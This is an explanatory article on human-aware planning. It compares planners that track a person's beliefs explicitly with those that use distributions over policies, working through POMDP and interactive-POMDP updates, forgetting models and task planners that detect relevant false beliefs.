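# Modelling a person's beliefs explicitly, or only through a distribution over their policies and values, in human-aware planning

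## Why a planner needs a model of what a person believes

A planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting their results. In human-aware planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, the planner also takes into account a model of the people the machine affects or works with. It needs this model because the results of the machine's actions often depend on what a person does next. For example, a robot that clears a path to the left-hand door helps no one if everyone leaves by the right-hand door. The planner therefore has to predict people as well as objects, and people are harder to predict because they act on their beliefs, some of which are false.

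*MindPower* (2025), a paper on household robots that run on vision-language models (AI models that take in both images and text), describes a case in which David puts a mug on the kitchen table and leaves. Mia comes in, puts the mug in the dishwasher and leaves. David returns and looks around for the mug. If a robot that watched all this assumed that David also knew where the mug was, it would expect him to walk to the dishwasher. But David still thinks the mug is on the table. Psychologists call this a first-order false belief, a wrong belief about a plain fact. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses the term for situations in which a user and a robot disagree about the state of the world.

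A robot must decide when to correct a person's false belief as well as detect it. In the *MindHelper* (2026) benchmark, the robot must stay silent while the belief is harmless and intervene once it blocks what the person is trying to do, such as when David cannot find an apple because it is in the refrigerator. To time this correctly, the robot must predict what the person will do because of the belief.

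It is less obvious that the planner has to represent the belief itself. In the classic false-belief test, a child hears that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Someone moves the marble while she is away, and the child has to predict where she will look for it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a person can pass with the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any beliefs to Sally. In the paper's account, intervening on behaviour differs from predicting it, because planning to change what somebody thinks, as in persuasion, requires a causal understanding of how beliefs produce actions.

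A designer can therefore have the planner track what the person believes and how observations change those beliefs, or have it keep a probability distribution over ways the person might behave and leave beliefs out.

### Where the field came from

Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024), in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, trace the consistent use of the term "human-aware" in AI to a group of roboticists in Toulouse. They cite *Task planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (Alami, Clodic and colleagues, 2005), which proposed a robot that plans for itself and the person together, to check that a task is feasible, share out the work and illustrate a possible course of action. Each action has a cost that reflects how difficult or pleasant it is for whoever performs it, and situations and sequences of actions that a person might find unacceptable add further costs. The group's motion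 planner favoured paths on which the person could see the robot coming. Montreuil, Clodic and Alami, in *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, turned the idea into a program called HATP, the Human Aware Task Planner, which looks for "socially acceptable" plans.

The models of people that Alami and colleagues had in mind covered abilities, preferences, position, posture and the regions a person can see, but not beliefs. Researchers added beliefs as they connected this work with theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. Tulli and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Devin and Alami with noting the connection. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, made it central to a research programme, arguing that people who work together build approximate models of each other's goals and capabilities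 and that machines will have to do the same. In one of Kambhampati's examples, a robot and its commander start a search-and-rescue mission with the same map. The robot, on the scene, finds debris across the shortest route, but the commander, who is elsewhere, still expects the robot to take it. The robot can clear the debris, which takes effort, or take another route and explain why.

Cognitive scientists studied the same problem by asking how people infer each other's mental states. *Intuitive Theories of Mind* (Baker, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2006) offered a "rational approach to false belief". *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) treated understanding an action as working out which mental states would have led a sensible planner to take it. The models of that period inferred goals and preferences. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum,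 2011) added beliefs that can be uncertain or wrong. In its opening example, Harold crosses the campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. The natural explanation is that he wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open, but a model that assumes he knows the true state of the world cannot represent that belief.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models a person's action as the result of what they want and what they currently believe. Their current belief results from what they perceive and what they believed before. A planner that leaves out belief has to connect what the person wants with what they do in some other way.

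### States, actions, rewards and policies

Most of the mathematics comes from the theory of sequential decisions, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard definitions. A *state* s describes everything about the situation that matters to the problem, such as which cupboard holds the mug. An *action* a is something the decision-maker can do. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the *reward* R(s, a) is a number measuring the immediate benefit of taking action a in state s. Together these make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

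A *policy* is a rule for behaving:

π(a | s) = the probability of choosing action a in state s

A history-dependent policy may use everything the decision-maker has observed so far, rather than only the current state. This is important for modelling people because they remember past observations.

To compare actions, a decision-maker has to look past the immediate reward. The *Q-value* does this:

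Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to. The value function V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that this is equivalent to the process having a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step.

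A perfectly rational person would always take the action with the highest Q-value. Real people do not, so most models of people soften the rule into a *Boltzmann policy*:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The person picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of β times their Q-value. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person chooses the best action more reliably. Only differences between Q-values matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some authors divide by a "temperature" instead of multiplying by β, which is equivalent when the temperature is 1/β. Tulli and colleagues call this noisily rational person the most widespread model of human decision-making in the literature they reviewed, and add that it falls short in many cases. For instance, it doesn't account for a person who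 makes the same mistake every time for a reason, such as a false belief. The model can be extended to include false beliefs.

### What the person cannot see

An MDP assumes that the decision-maker always knows the current state. The *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, drops the assumption. It has six parts:

(S, A, T, R, Ω, O)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions; T and R are as before. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The decision-maker sees o but not s′, so it has to infer the current state from its observations.

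The result of that work is a *belief state* b, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief state into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability of having arrived in s′, given what the decision-maker believed before. The factor O raises that probability if the observation fits s′ and lowers it otherwise, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

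Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot in a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. An attempt to move east works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot west, though a move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. The robot starts out equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. If it tries to move east and does not see the goal, its belief state becomes 0.1 for cell 1, 0.45 for cell 2 and 0.45 for cell 4. After a second attempt, again without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. Failing to see the goal is evidence that the robot was not in cell 2 before the move, because from there it would probably have reached the goal.

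Given a correct model of the world, the belief state is also a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the decision-maker has it, further details of past actions and observations add nothing about the current state. This is attractive to planners because they can use a handful of probabilities in place of a long history.

When only one step remains, the Q-value of an action under a belief state is a weighted average:

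Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a)

The reward for a belief state is an average of the rewards for each possible state, weighted by how likely the decision-maker thinks each state is. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that this looks strange, as if one could earn reward by believing oneself in a good state. They answer that the belief state comes from a correct model of the world, so the average is the true expected reward. This answer fails when a person has a false belief. The average is then the reward the person expects, which explains what they do, but the reward they get depends on the actual state. A planner meant to help the person needs both quantities, so it needs two distributions over the same world, its own belief state and the person's.

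### Anna and the mug

Take a kitchen with two closed cupboards. A mug is in the right one, and the robot knows this. Anna comes in wanting the mug, which is worth 10 to her, and believes with probability 0.8 that it is on the left. Only the first cupboard she opens counts, and an empty one is worth nothing. Her Q-values are then

Q(left) = 0.8 × 10 = 8 and Q(right) = 0.2 × 10 = 2.

With β = 0.5, the Boltzmann policy has her open the left cupboard with probability

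exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.953.

Suppose the robot ignores Anna's belief and plans as if she knew what it knows. It would put her Q-values at 0 for left and 10 for right, and the same formula would give a probability of about 0.007 that she opens the left cupboard. The robot would be almost certain of the wrong action, even though it had the mug's location, Anna's wishes and her degree of reliability correct. Lowering β, which treats Anna as less reliable, would not make "left" the likelier choice, because its predicted probability only rises towards one half as β falls towards zero.

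The example simplifies the robot's task by giving it the figure of 0.8. In a real kitchen, the robot would have to infer what Anna believes from what she has seen and done, and it could be wrong. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) distinguish the person's own model of the task from the machine's estimate of that model. They found that systems that supply people with missing information about a task tend to treat the two as identical.

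### What the planner's state contains

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes any decision-maker by an internal state, a rule that updates that state after each observation, and a policy that chooses an action based on the state. These three parts are a convenient way to specify how much of a person a planner represents.

With an *explicit belief model*, the planner's state includes the person's beliefs, or the memory that produces them, alongside facts about the world. The model also includes an update rule, which the planner can use to compute how the beliefs would change if the person saw or heard something. The beliefs need not be probabilities. The planner in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) gives the robot and the human separate sets of beliefs, and the human's set may include false statements.

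An *indirect representation* is a probability distribution over the policies or value functions the person might be acting on. The planner's state contains an index, such as "policy 3", and no separate variable for what the person believes. *A Human-Aware Robot Task Planner* (Cirillo, Karlsson and Saffiotti, 2009) describes an early example, tested on a robot vacuum cleaner that must never be in the same room as the resident. The planner's state holds the condition of the apartment, the times at which the robot and the resident finished their latest actions, and the resident's remaining agenda, which is a plain list of actions such as watching television and then eating dinner. A separate module supplies several possible agendas with their probabilities, and the planner narrows them down using its observations. This design is sensible for avoiding the resident, because the robot needs to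 know where the resident will be and has little need to know why.

Some systems fall between these descriptions. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) represents the person by a finite-state controller, whose nodes specify actions and whose transitions between nodes depend on the latest action and observation. The robot's planning state includes the person's current node. That node works as a memory but carries no probability for any particular fact, although the algorithm that builds the controller uses belief states to create the nodes.

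Designers often leave people's beliefs implicit. Tulli and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on sequential decision-making from four major AI conferences and found that most do not explicitly represent people's mental models. Many instead build in fixed assumptions about people, which saves the designers the work of explicit modelling. Tulli and colleagues thought this could be limiting but was effective in the scenarios those papers consider.

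A second visitor to the kitchen, Ben, shows why the choice is not trivial. He wants a bowl, which is worth 8 to him, and he knows that it is in the left cupboard. The right cupboard has a plate, a poor substitute worth 2 to him. His Q-values are therefore 8 for left and 2 for right, wherever the mug is.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | the mug, worth 10 | the bowl, worth 8 |
| Believes | mug on the left with probability 0.8 (false: it is on the right) | bowl on the left (true) |
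| Q-values, left and right | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| Probability of opening the left cupboard, β = 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

An explicit belief model has different entries for Anna and Ben because they have different desires and beliefs. An indirect representation that stores only the Q-values has the same entry, 8 and 2, for both. The two representations predict equally well which cupboard each person opens first, since Anna and Ben each open the left one first with probability 0.953.

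## Tracking a person's beliefs with probabilities

An explicit belief model distinguishes Anna from Ben because it stores what each believes. These stored beliefs go out of date as soon as people see or hear something new. If the mug clinks in the right-hand cupboard while Anna is in the room, the 0.8 probability she assigns to the left-hand cupboard should fall. The robot has to estimate the new probability without knowing whether she heard the clink.

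Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, give a general method for this, the *interactive POMDP*. In an ordinary POMDP, the planner's belief state covers only the physical world, and the planner has to treat whatever other people do as random noise. An interactive POMDP adds a model of the other agent to the state, which becomes a pair:

(s, m) = (physical state, model of the other agent)

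The planner's belief state is then a probability distribution over pairs, each combining a state of the world with the person's belief about it. In the kitchen, one pair might be "the mug is on the right, and Anna thinks it is in the left cupboard with probability 0.8", and another might be the same but with probability 0.3. The robot can be certain where the mug is and still be unsure what Anna believes.

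### What the model of the other agent contains

An *intentional* model describes the other agent as a decision-maker with its own POMDP. It contains the agent's belief state, actions, possible observations, transition and observation functions, rewards, and a rule for adding up rewards over time. For Anna, it would record that she wants the mug, that she cannot see into closed cupboards, and that she currently assigns a probability of 0.8 to the mug being in the left one. The planner predicts her actions by solving her decision problem from her point of view.

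A *subintentional* model is only a rule that turns a history of observations into action probabilities, without representing beliefs, preferences or rationality. The simplest rule makes every action equally likely. Another, which game theorists call fictitious play, assumes that the other agent draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, which the planner gradually learns. That is a very simple indirect representation. Finite-state controllers, such as the one You and colleagues use, also count as subintentional, although their nodes serve as a memory. The planner can hold both kinds of model at once, for example by assigning probability 0.7 to an intentional model of Anna and 0.3 to one in which she opens cupboards at random.

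Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also require that no agent can directly observe or change another's model. To change Anna's belief, the robot therefore has to do something she will notice, such as opening the right-hand cupboard in front of her.

### The update

The planner updates its belief state in two steps. In the *prediction* step, it takes each pair it considers possible and works out what the person would do, how the world would change, what the person would then observe, and what they would believe afterwards. In the *correction* step, it reweights the results using its own observation. Writing b for the planner's belief state and bₕ for the person's, the prediction for a given action aₕ by the person is

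b̂(s′, b′ₕ) = Σ b(s, bₕ) · P(aₕ | bₕ) · T(s, a, s′) · Σ Oₕ(s′, a, oₕ) · U(bₕ, aₕ, oₕ, b′ₕ)

The first sum runs over all pairs (s, bₕ), and the second over everything the person might observe. The letter a stands for both agents' actions together. Oₕ is the probability that the person observes oₕ. U equals 1 if Bayes' rule turns the belief bₕ into b′ₕ after that action and observation, and 0 otherwise. The planner then observes o and corrects the prediction:

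b′(s′, b′ₕ) ∝ Σ O(s′, a, o) · b̂(s′, b′ₕ)

This sum runs over the person's possible actions, because the planner may not have seen which one they took. The sign ∝ means that the planner rescales the results to add up to 1.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi work through the update in a game with a tiger behind one door and a prize behind the other. The payoff is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger, and −1 for listening for a growl. A listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Two players act at the same time, and each can also hear, with 90% accuracy, the creak of a door the other opens. After either player opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again.

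Suppose the planner does not know where the tiger is, and knows that the other player does not know either. A player with even odds does best to listen, so the planner predicts that the other player will do so. The other player will then give "left" a probability of 0.85 after a growl from the left, or 0.15 after a growl from the right. The planner cannot tell which growl the other player heard, so it keeps both possibilities. The chance that the tiger is on the left and the other player hears it there is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. The planner itself then hears a growl from the left and no creak.

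| Tiger | Other player's probability for "left" | After prediction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The first two rows of the last column add up to 0.85, the planner's own probability that the tiger is on the left. The first and third rows add up to 0.745, its probability that the other player leans left. The planner can use its evidence about the tiger to infer something about what the other player probably heard, but there is still about one chance in four that the other player leans right. A planner that assumed everyone shared its belief would miss this possibility.

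### What the extra modelling gains

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this planner with an ordinary POMDP that treats the other player's actions as noise, with a fixed probability of 0.1 for opening each door and 0.8 for listening. With one step left, the two planners do equally well. With two steps left, the interactive planner does better, but only because it accounts for how much time the other player has left. Tracking beliefs starts to help at three steps, when what the other player hears can affect what it does next. By the second step of a three-step game, the interactive planner assigns a probability of 0.966 to the other player listening, while the noise model still assigns 0.8.

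The gain comes partly from recognising what the other player does not know. If the planner hears a creak, the other player has probably opened a door and the game has moved the tiger. The other player then has no information about the new position and will not open a door on the next two turns, so the planner can listen twice and trust what it hears.

These results were calculated for a small game with a perfectly rational opponent. In the original formula, P(aₕ | bₕ) is zero for every action except the best one, or, if several actions tie for best, the probability is split equally among them. A single mistake by a real person would therefore rule out the correct model of them. Replacing this term with a Boltzmann policy would avoid the problem, since a mistake would then only lower the model's probability.

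### Beliefs about beliefs

Anna may also have beliefs about the robot. If she thinks it knows where the mug is, she might wait for it to point. To predict this, the robot must represent what Anna believes it believes, and she may also have beliefs about what the robot thinks about her. The definition sets no limit on this nesting, and with unlimited nesting a computer can only produce closer and closer approximations of the beliefs.

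Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop beliefs about beliefs from nesting forever by building them up in a finite number of levels. A level-0 belief covers only the physical world, a level-1 belief also covers the other agent's level-0 models, a level-2 belief adds the other agent's level-1 models, and so on. A level-0 agent treats everyone else's actions as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. The computer solves the level-0 problems first, then uses the predicted actions to solve level 1, then level 2, and so on up to the planner's own decision.

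With this cut-off, each agent assumes that it reasons more deeply than the other, so it can mispredict someone who reasons just as deeply (Albrecht and Stone, 2018, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*). In practice, a few levels may be enough. Albrecht and Stone cite a model by Camerer and colleagues, fitted to a large body of data on people playing games, that estimated an average reasoning depth of 1.5 levels. They also cite experiments by de Weerd and colleagues in which artificial players gained no significant benefit from reasoning deeper than two levels.

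### The cost of nesting

If the planner considers M models of the other agent at each level, planning with l levels means solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Solving even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard for a fixed number of steps, so no known method is efficient in general. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

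Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the work with a *particle filter*. This technique replaces a full probability distribution with a sample of concrete guesses, or particles, and keeps more copies of the guesses that fit the evidence. In their version each particle contains a physical state and a belief for the other agent. For each particle, the program

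1. solves the other agent's decision problem and picks an action for it;
2. moves the physical state forward;
3. splits the particle into one copy for each thing the other agent might observe, and updates that agent's belief in each copy;
4. weights each copy by the probability of the other agent's observation times the probability of the planner's own;
5. draws a new sample of the original size in proportion to the weights.

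In the tiger game, two starting particles become four, because the other player might hear a growl from either side. In one of the four, the tiger is on the left and the other player hears a growl from the left. The probability of hearing the growl from that side, given where the tiger is, is 0.85. The planner's own observation, a growl from the left and no creak, has probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765. The particle's weight is the product of these two probabilities, about 0.65.

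With 500 particles, this update took 0.148 seconds at level 1 on a desktop computer of the time. A method that divides the space of beliefs into a regular grid took about 22 seconds to reach comparable accuracy. At level 2, the particle filter needed 2 minutes 23 seconds, nearly a thousand times as long as at level 1, because each of the 500 particles contained a belief represented by 500 more particles. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but the number of particles would still grow exponentially with the depth of nesting.

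The computation required still shapes current designs. A 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* identifies the exponential growth as the critical issue for recursive models, and proposes representing everybody's beliefs together as one point in a continuous space, without nesting. *NestRL* (2026), a method for training machines to work with human partners, replaces the exact belief update with a learned summary of the interaction so far. The summary works as a memory, but its numbers need not represent the probabilities of particular facts. Other researchers merge models that predict the same behaviour, or replace the probabilities with logical statements about who knows what.

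Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, keep the nested beliefs of an interactive POMDP but do not solve it for a plan, which is the most computationally demanding part. In their study, people taught a computer a rule for sorting cards, and the computer tracked what each teacher thought it had learned. Some of its models of the teacher included a bias, such as a tendency to keep showing cards that resemble the rule and neglect those that would rule out alternatives. The computer gave more weight to the models that matched the teacher's choices. When it detected a gap between what it had learned and what the teacher seemed to think it had learned, it told the teacher which alternative it had not yet excluded. The 30 teachers whose data Callaghan and colleagues analysed chose significantly more informative cards with this learner than with one that did not model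 them.

### A person who forgets

The other player in the tiger game remembers everything it has heard, but a person who saw the mug go into the right-hand cupboard this morning may have forgotten by the evening. They will then search in the wrong place even if their reasoning is sound. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models such a person as acting sensibly on a belief computed from damaged memories.

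Their model has three parts. The first is a *memory process*:

h̃ₜ ~ f_θ(h̃ₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

Here h̃ₜ is what the person remembers at time t of everything they have observed and done. The function f_θ takes the previous memory, adds the latest observation and action, and randomly damages the contents. The number θ measures how limited the person's memory is.

The second part is the *biased belief*, which the person gets by applying Bayes' rule to what they remember:

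b̃ₜ(sₜ) ∝ Σ P(s₀) · O(õ₀ | s₀) · ∏ O(õᵢ | sᵢ) · T(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, ãᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over every sequence of past states that could have led to sₜ, and the product runs over the steps from 1 to t. The tildes on õ and ã mark remembered observations and actions, which may differ from the real ones. The usual one-step update does not work here because forgetting changes old evidence. If Anna forgets something she saw an hour ago, it should no longer influence what she believes now, so the model has to recompute her belief from everything she still remembers.

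The third part gives the probability of each action, using a Boltzmann policy on the biased belief:

P(a | b̃; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(b̃, a; θ))

Since the Q-values depend on θ, the person takes their own forgetfulness into account when choosing what to do. For example, someone with a poor memory might look twice, or check again just before a decision.

### Inferring the forgetting rate and the belief

An assistant does not know θ or what the person currently remembers, and has to infer both from the person's actions. Zhu and colleagues use a *nested particle filter*, which keeps an outer set of guesses for θ and, for each of these, an inner set of guesses about the person's memory. After each action, it does the following:

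1. It goes through the outer guesses θⁱ in turn.
2. For each of these, it goes through the inner guesses h̃ⁱʲ.
3. It runs the memory process with θⁱ to draw an updated memory, which may have lost something.
4. It computes the belief that a person with this memory would hold.
5. It computes Lⁱʲ, the probability that a person with this belief would take the action the assistant saw.
6. It multiplies the weight of each inner guess by Lⁱʲ.
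7. It multiplies the weight of each outer guess by the sum of its new inner weights, and rescales so that the outer weights add up to 1.
8. It rescales the inner weights within each outer guess in the same way.

An invented example shows how one action can inform both levels. Suppose the filter has two equally likely guesses, θ = 0 and θ = 0.7, each with two equally weighted memories. Under θ = 0, both memories are intact. Under θ = 0.7, one is intact and the other is lost. The person then turns back to look at something they have already seen. Somebody who still remembers it would do this with probability 0.05, and somebody who has forgotten it with probability 0.75. The action therefore has probability 0.05 under θ = 0 and an average probability of 0.4 under θ = 0.7. The weight of θ = 0.7 rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / 0.45, or about 0.89, and within that guess the weight of the lost memory rises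 from 0.5 to about 0.94. The assistant has learned that the person is probably forgetful and has probably forgotten this particular thing.

Exact inference would require computation of order O(|S|^t · t!), where |S| is the number of states and t the number of steps so far. The filter requires O(N_θ · N_h · t · |S|), where N_θ is the number of outer guesses and N_h the number of memories for each. With 10 states, 10 steps, 11 values of θ and 100 memories for each, the first formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ and the second 110,000. Each filter update still takes more computation as the interaction gets longer, because the filter recomputes each belief from the full memory. Neither formula includes working out how a person with each value of θ would behave. Zhu and colleagues did this in advance, using reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each of 11 values.

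### Results in a simulated maze

Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. The simulated user starts in a corridor and sees only the nearby squares. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm at the top is the goal. A correct choice earns a reward that shrinks with the time taken, and a wrong one earns nothing. At every step, the user forgets each sighting of the object with probability θ.

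The policies produced recognisable habits. With θ = 0, the user looked once and went straight to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, the user stayed to collect several sightings, which makes sense because one sighting has only a 0.6³ (about 0.22) chance of surviving three rounds of forgetting. If the user looks on three successive steps, so that the sightings go through three, four and five rounds, the chance that at least one survives is about 0.37. With θ = 0.7, the user often forgot on the way and went back to check. With θ = 1, the user guessed without looking.

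To test the filter, Zhu and colleagues started it with all 11 values of θ equally likely and ran it on observations of simulated users for 100 steps, over several runs of the maze. The gap between the filter's average estimate of θ and the true value had shrunk by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78, and ended at 0.0087 on average. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three runs. Because different values can produce similar behaviour, the filter also gave substantial probability to 0.6 for a while when the true value was 0.4. In the setting that the paper's appendix describes as the most random, the filter learned more slowly and less accurately, because random actions reveal less about memory.

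The test favoured the filter. It used the same model that generated the users' behaviour, so it only had to estimate one unknown number. Both the users and the filter had a correct model of the maze, and the filter was also given the form of the memory process. It had access to every observation the user received, while the planner in the tiger game had to allow for growls it could not detect. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their simple memory model is probably too crude for realistic users. It would not fit somebody who misremembers which object they saw instead of forgetting it.

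They then used the filter's estimates in an assistant that was given the goal's location. At each step, it could do nothing without penalty, remind the user of an earlier observation for a small penalty, or recommend an action for a larger one. They trained it to choose among these with reinforcement learning. It rarely intervened for users with θ of 0.3 or less. For values from 0.4 to 0.8, it gave many more reminders, along with some direct advice, typically just before the user had to choose an arm. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on direct advice, because these users would probably forget a reminder at once.

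Zhu and colleagues report which kinds of help the assistant chose, but not how much more often users reached the goal because of that help. They also fixed in advance how simulated users respond. These users always believe a reminder, which restores the lost memory, but follow direct advice only when unsure what to do. A real person might ignore a reminder or distrust the assistant, and the assistant's model cannot represent either reaction.

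## Task planners that keep a separate record of what the person knows

Probabilistic belief tracking needs many numbers, such as the chance that a person hears a growl or forgets a sighting. In a household task, a designer can often just track whether the person was in the room when something happened. Researchers in Toulouse have built on the HATP program to develop planners that keep separate lists of facts for the robot and the person, and update the person's list according to where the person is.

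*Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) describes a robot and a person cooking pasta. A pot of water is on the kitchen stove, and the pasta is in the next room. The person has to fetch the pasta and pour it in, but only once the stove is on and the water is salted. The robot turns on the stove, and either of them can add the salt. The robot also has to clean the counter, which doesn't concern the person. They have not agreed on an order, and the robot cannot give the person instructions, so its plan has to cover whatever the person might do first.

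### What the planner stores

For every fact, the planner stores the robot's value, which it treats as true, and an estimate of the value the person believes. It also stores the place the fact belongs to and whether people there can see it. Anyone in that place can see an *observable* fact, such as whether the stove is on. An *inferable* fact, such as whether the water contains salt, is not visible, and people learn it by performing or watching the action that changes it.

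*Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) describes an earlier version of the planner and illustrates the difference with a cup of coffee. While a man is looking away, the robot adds sugar to his coffee and pushes the cup towards him. When he looks back, he can see that the cup has moved but not that the coffee has sugar in it.

The planner's state also includes an agenda for the robot and one for the person. Each is a *hierarchical task network*, which breaks a task such as "cook pasta" into smaller tasks until only single actions remain. To predict what the person will do next, the planner breaks down their agenda using their list of facts instead of its own.

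### How being in the same place updates the record

Two agents are *co-present* when they are in the same place. The designer divides the environment into places so that anyone inside one notices what others there are doing and sees every observable fact there. After each action, the planner updates the person's list in two steps:

1. *Inference.* If the action changes a fact, the person's value for it changes too, provided that the person performed the action or was co-present with the agent that did.
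2. *Observation.* The person's value for every observable fact in their current place becomes the true value.

All other entries in the person's list stay as they were. So whenever the robot changes something while the person is elsewhere, only the robot's entry changes, and the person then holds a false belief.

These two rules apply to every action, so the designer only has to describe what each action does to the world. In much of *epistemic planning* (planning that reasons about what agents know and believe), the designer also has to describe how each action changes each agent's beliefs.

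### Speaking, waiting or staying silent

Suppose the person goes to fetch the pasta before anyone has added salt. The table follows one possible plan. Each cell gives the true value, then the value the person believes.

| Latest action | Stove on? | Salt in water? | Counter clean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person goes to the next room | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Robot turns on the stove | yes / no | no / no | no / no |
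| Robot adds salt | yes / no | yes / no | no / no |
| Person returns with the pasta | yes / yes | yes / no | no / no |
| Robot cleans the counter | yes / yes | yes / no | yes / yes |
| Robot tells the person about the salt | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |

The person comes back with two false beliefs. Seeing the stove corrects one, but nothing in the kitchen shows that the salt has already been added. The planner checks whether the remaining false belief matters by breaking down the person's agenda twice, once using the person's beliefs and once using the true facts. If the two versions give different next actions, or the same actions with different effects, the false belief is *relevant*. Here the person would add salt again, whereas someone who knew the true facts would pour in the pasta, so the planner has to deal with the belief.

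One remedy is for the planner to tell the person what they have wrong. It lists the facts the person is wrong about and searches for the smallest set of corrections that leaves no relevant false belief. In this case, it only has to mention the salt.

The robot can also prevent a false belief by waiting. The planner traces the belief back to the action that caused it and adds a branch in which the robot turns on the stove but doesn't add the salt until the person is back to see it. The planner considers waiting only when the person would be wrong about a single inferable fact and was not already wrong about it at the start.

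If the person instead adds the salt before leaving and sees the robot turn on the stove, the robot can clean the counter while they are away. They return believing the counter is still dirty, but this does not affect what they do next, so the robot does not correct the belief.

The relevance test is based only on the person's next action. It does not calculate how much harm a mistake would do, so the planner intervenes even when there would be almost none. Favier and colleagues called their 2022 version "myopic" for this reason, and the 2023 version uses the same test.

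### Results in three simulated tasks

Favier and colleagues tested the 2023 planner on the cooking task and two others. In one, the robot and the person fill boxes with balls, and the person leaves to fetch more when the bucket runs low. In the other, they service a car. The robot tops up the fluids and the person checks the lights. Each task had 512 versions, which varied the starting facts, the starting beliefs and who acted first. In 87.5% of the versions, the person began with at least one false belief.

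The test compared the extended planner with the original, HATP/EHDA. The original also keeps separate beliefs for the person, but it relies on the designer to write special rules for updating them, and the test did not include such rules.

| Task | Problems HATP/EHDA solved | Problems the new planner solved | New plans that include speech | The same, with waiting allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 18.6% | 100% | 69.5% | 65.2% |
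| Boxes | 25.0% | 100% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Car | 12.5% | 100% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Average | 18.7% | 100% | 72.6% | 68.1% |

HATP/EHDA solved every problem in which the person's beliefs were correct at the start, but only 7.1% of the others. In the 2022 tests, which used the cooking and box tasks, about four fifths of its failures came from an action that was impossible in reality, such as fetching pasta from a room that had none. The rest were deadlocks, in which the person waited for the robot to add salt that was already in the pot.

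The new planner's perfect score shows that its plans work for a simulated person whose beliefs change exactly as the two rules predict, but not that real people's beliefs follow those rules. The group has run a study with 25 participants, which compared a simulated robot that adapted to people's choices with one that made people adapt to its own (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2025, *A Model of Compliant and Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner*). It did not test the belief rules. People might also reject a correction even when they need it. *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots* (2025) points out that researchers have paid little attention to whether people accept such corrections.

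### When the person is unsure what happened

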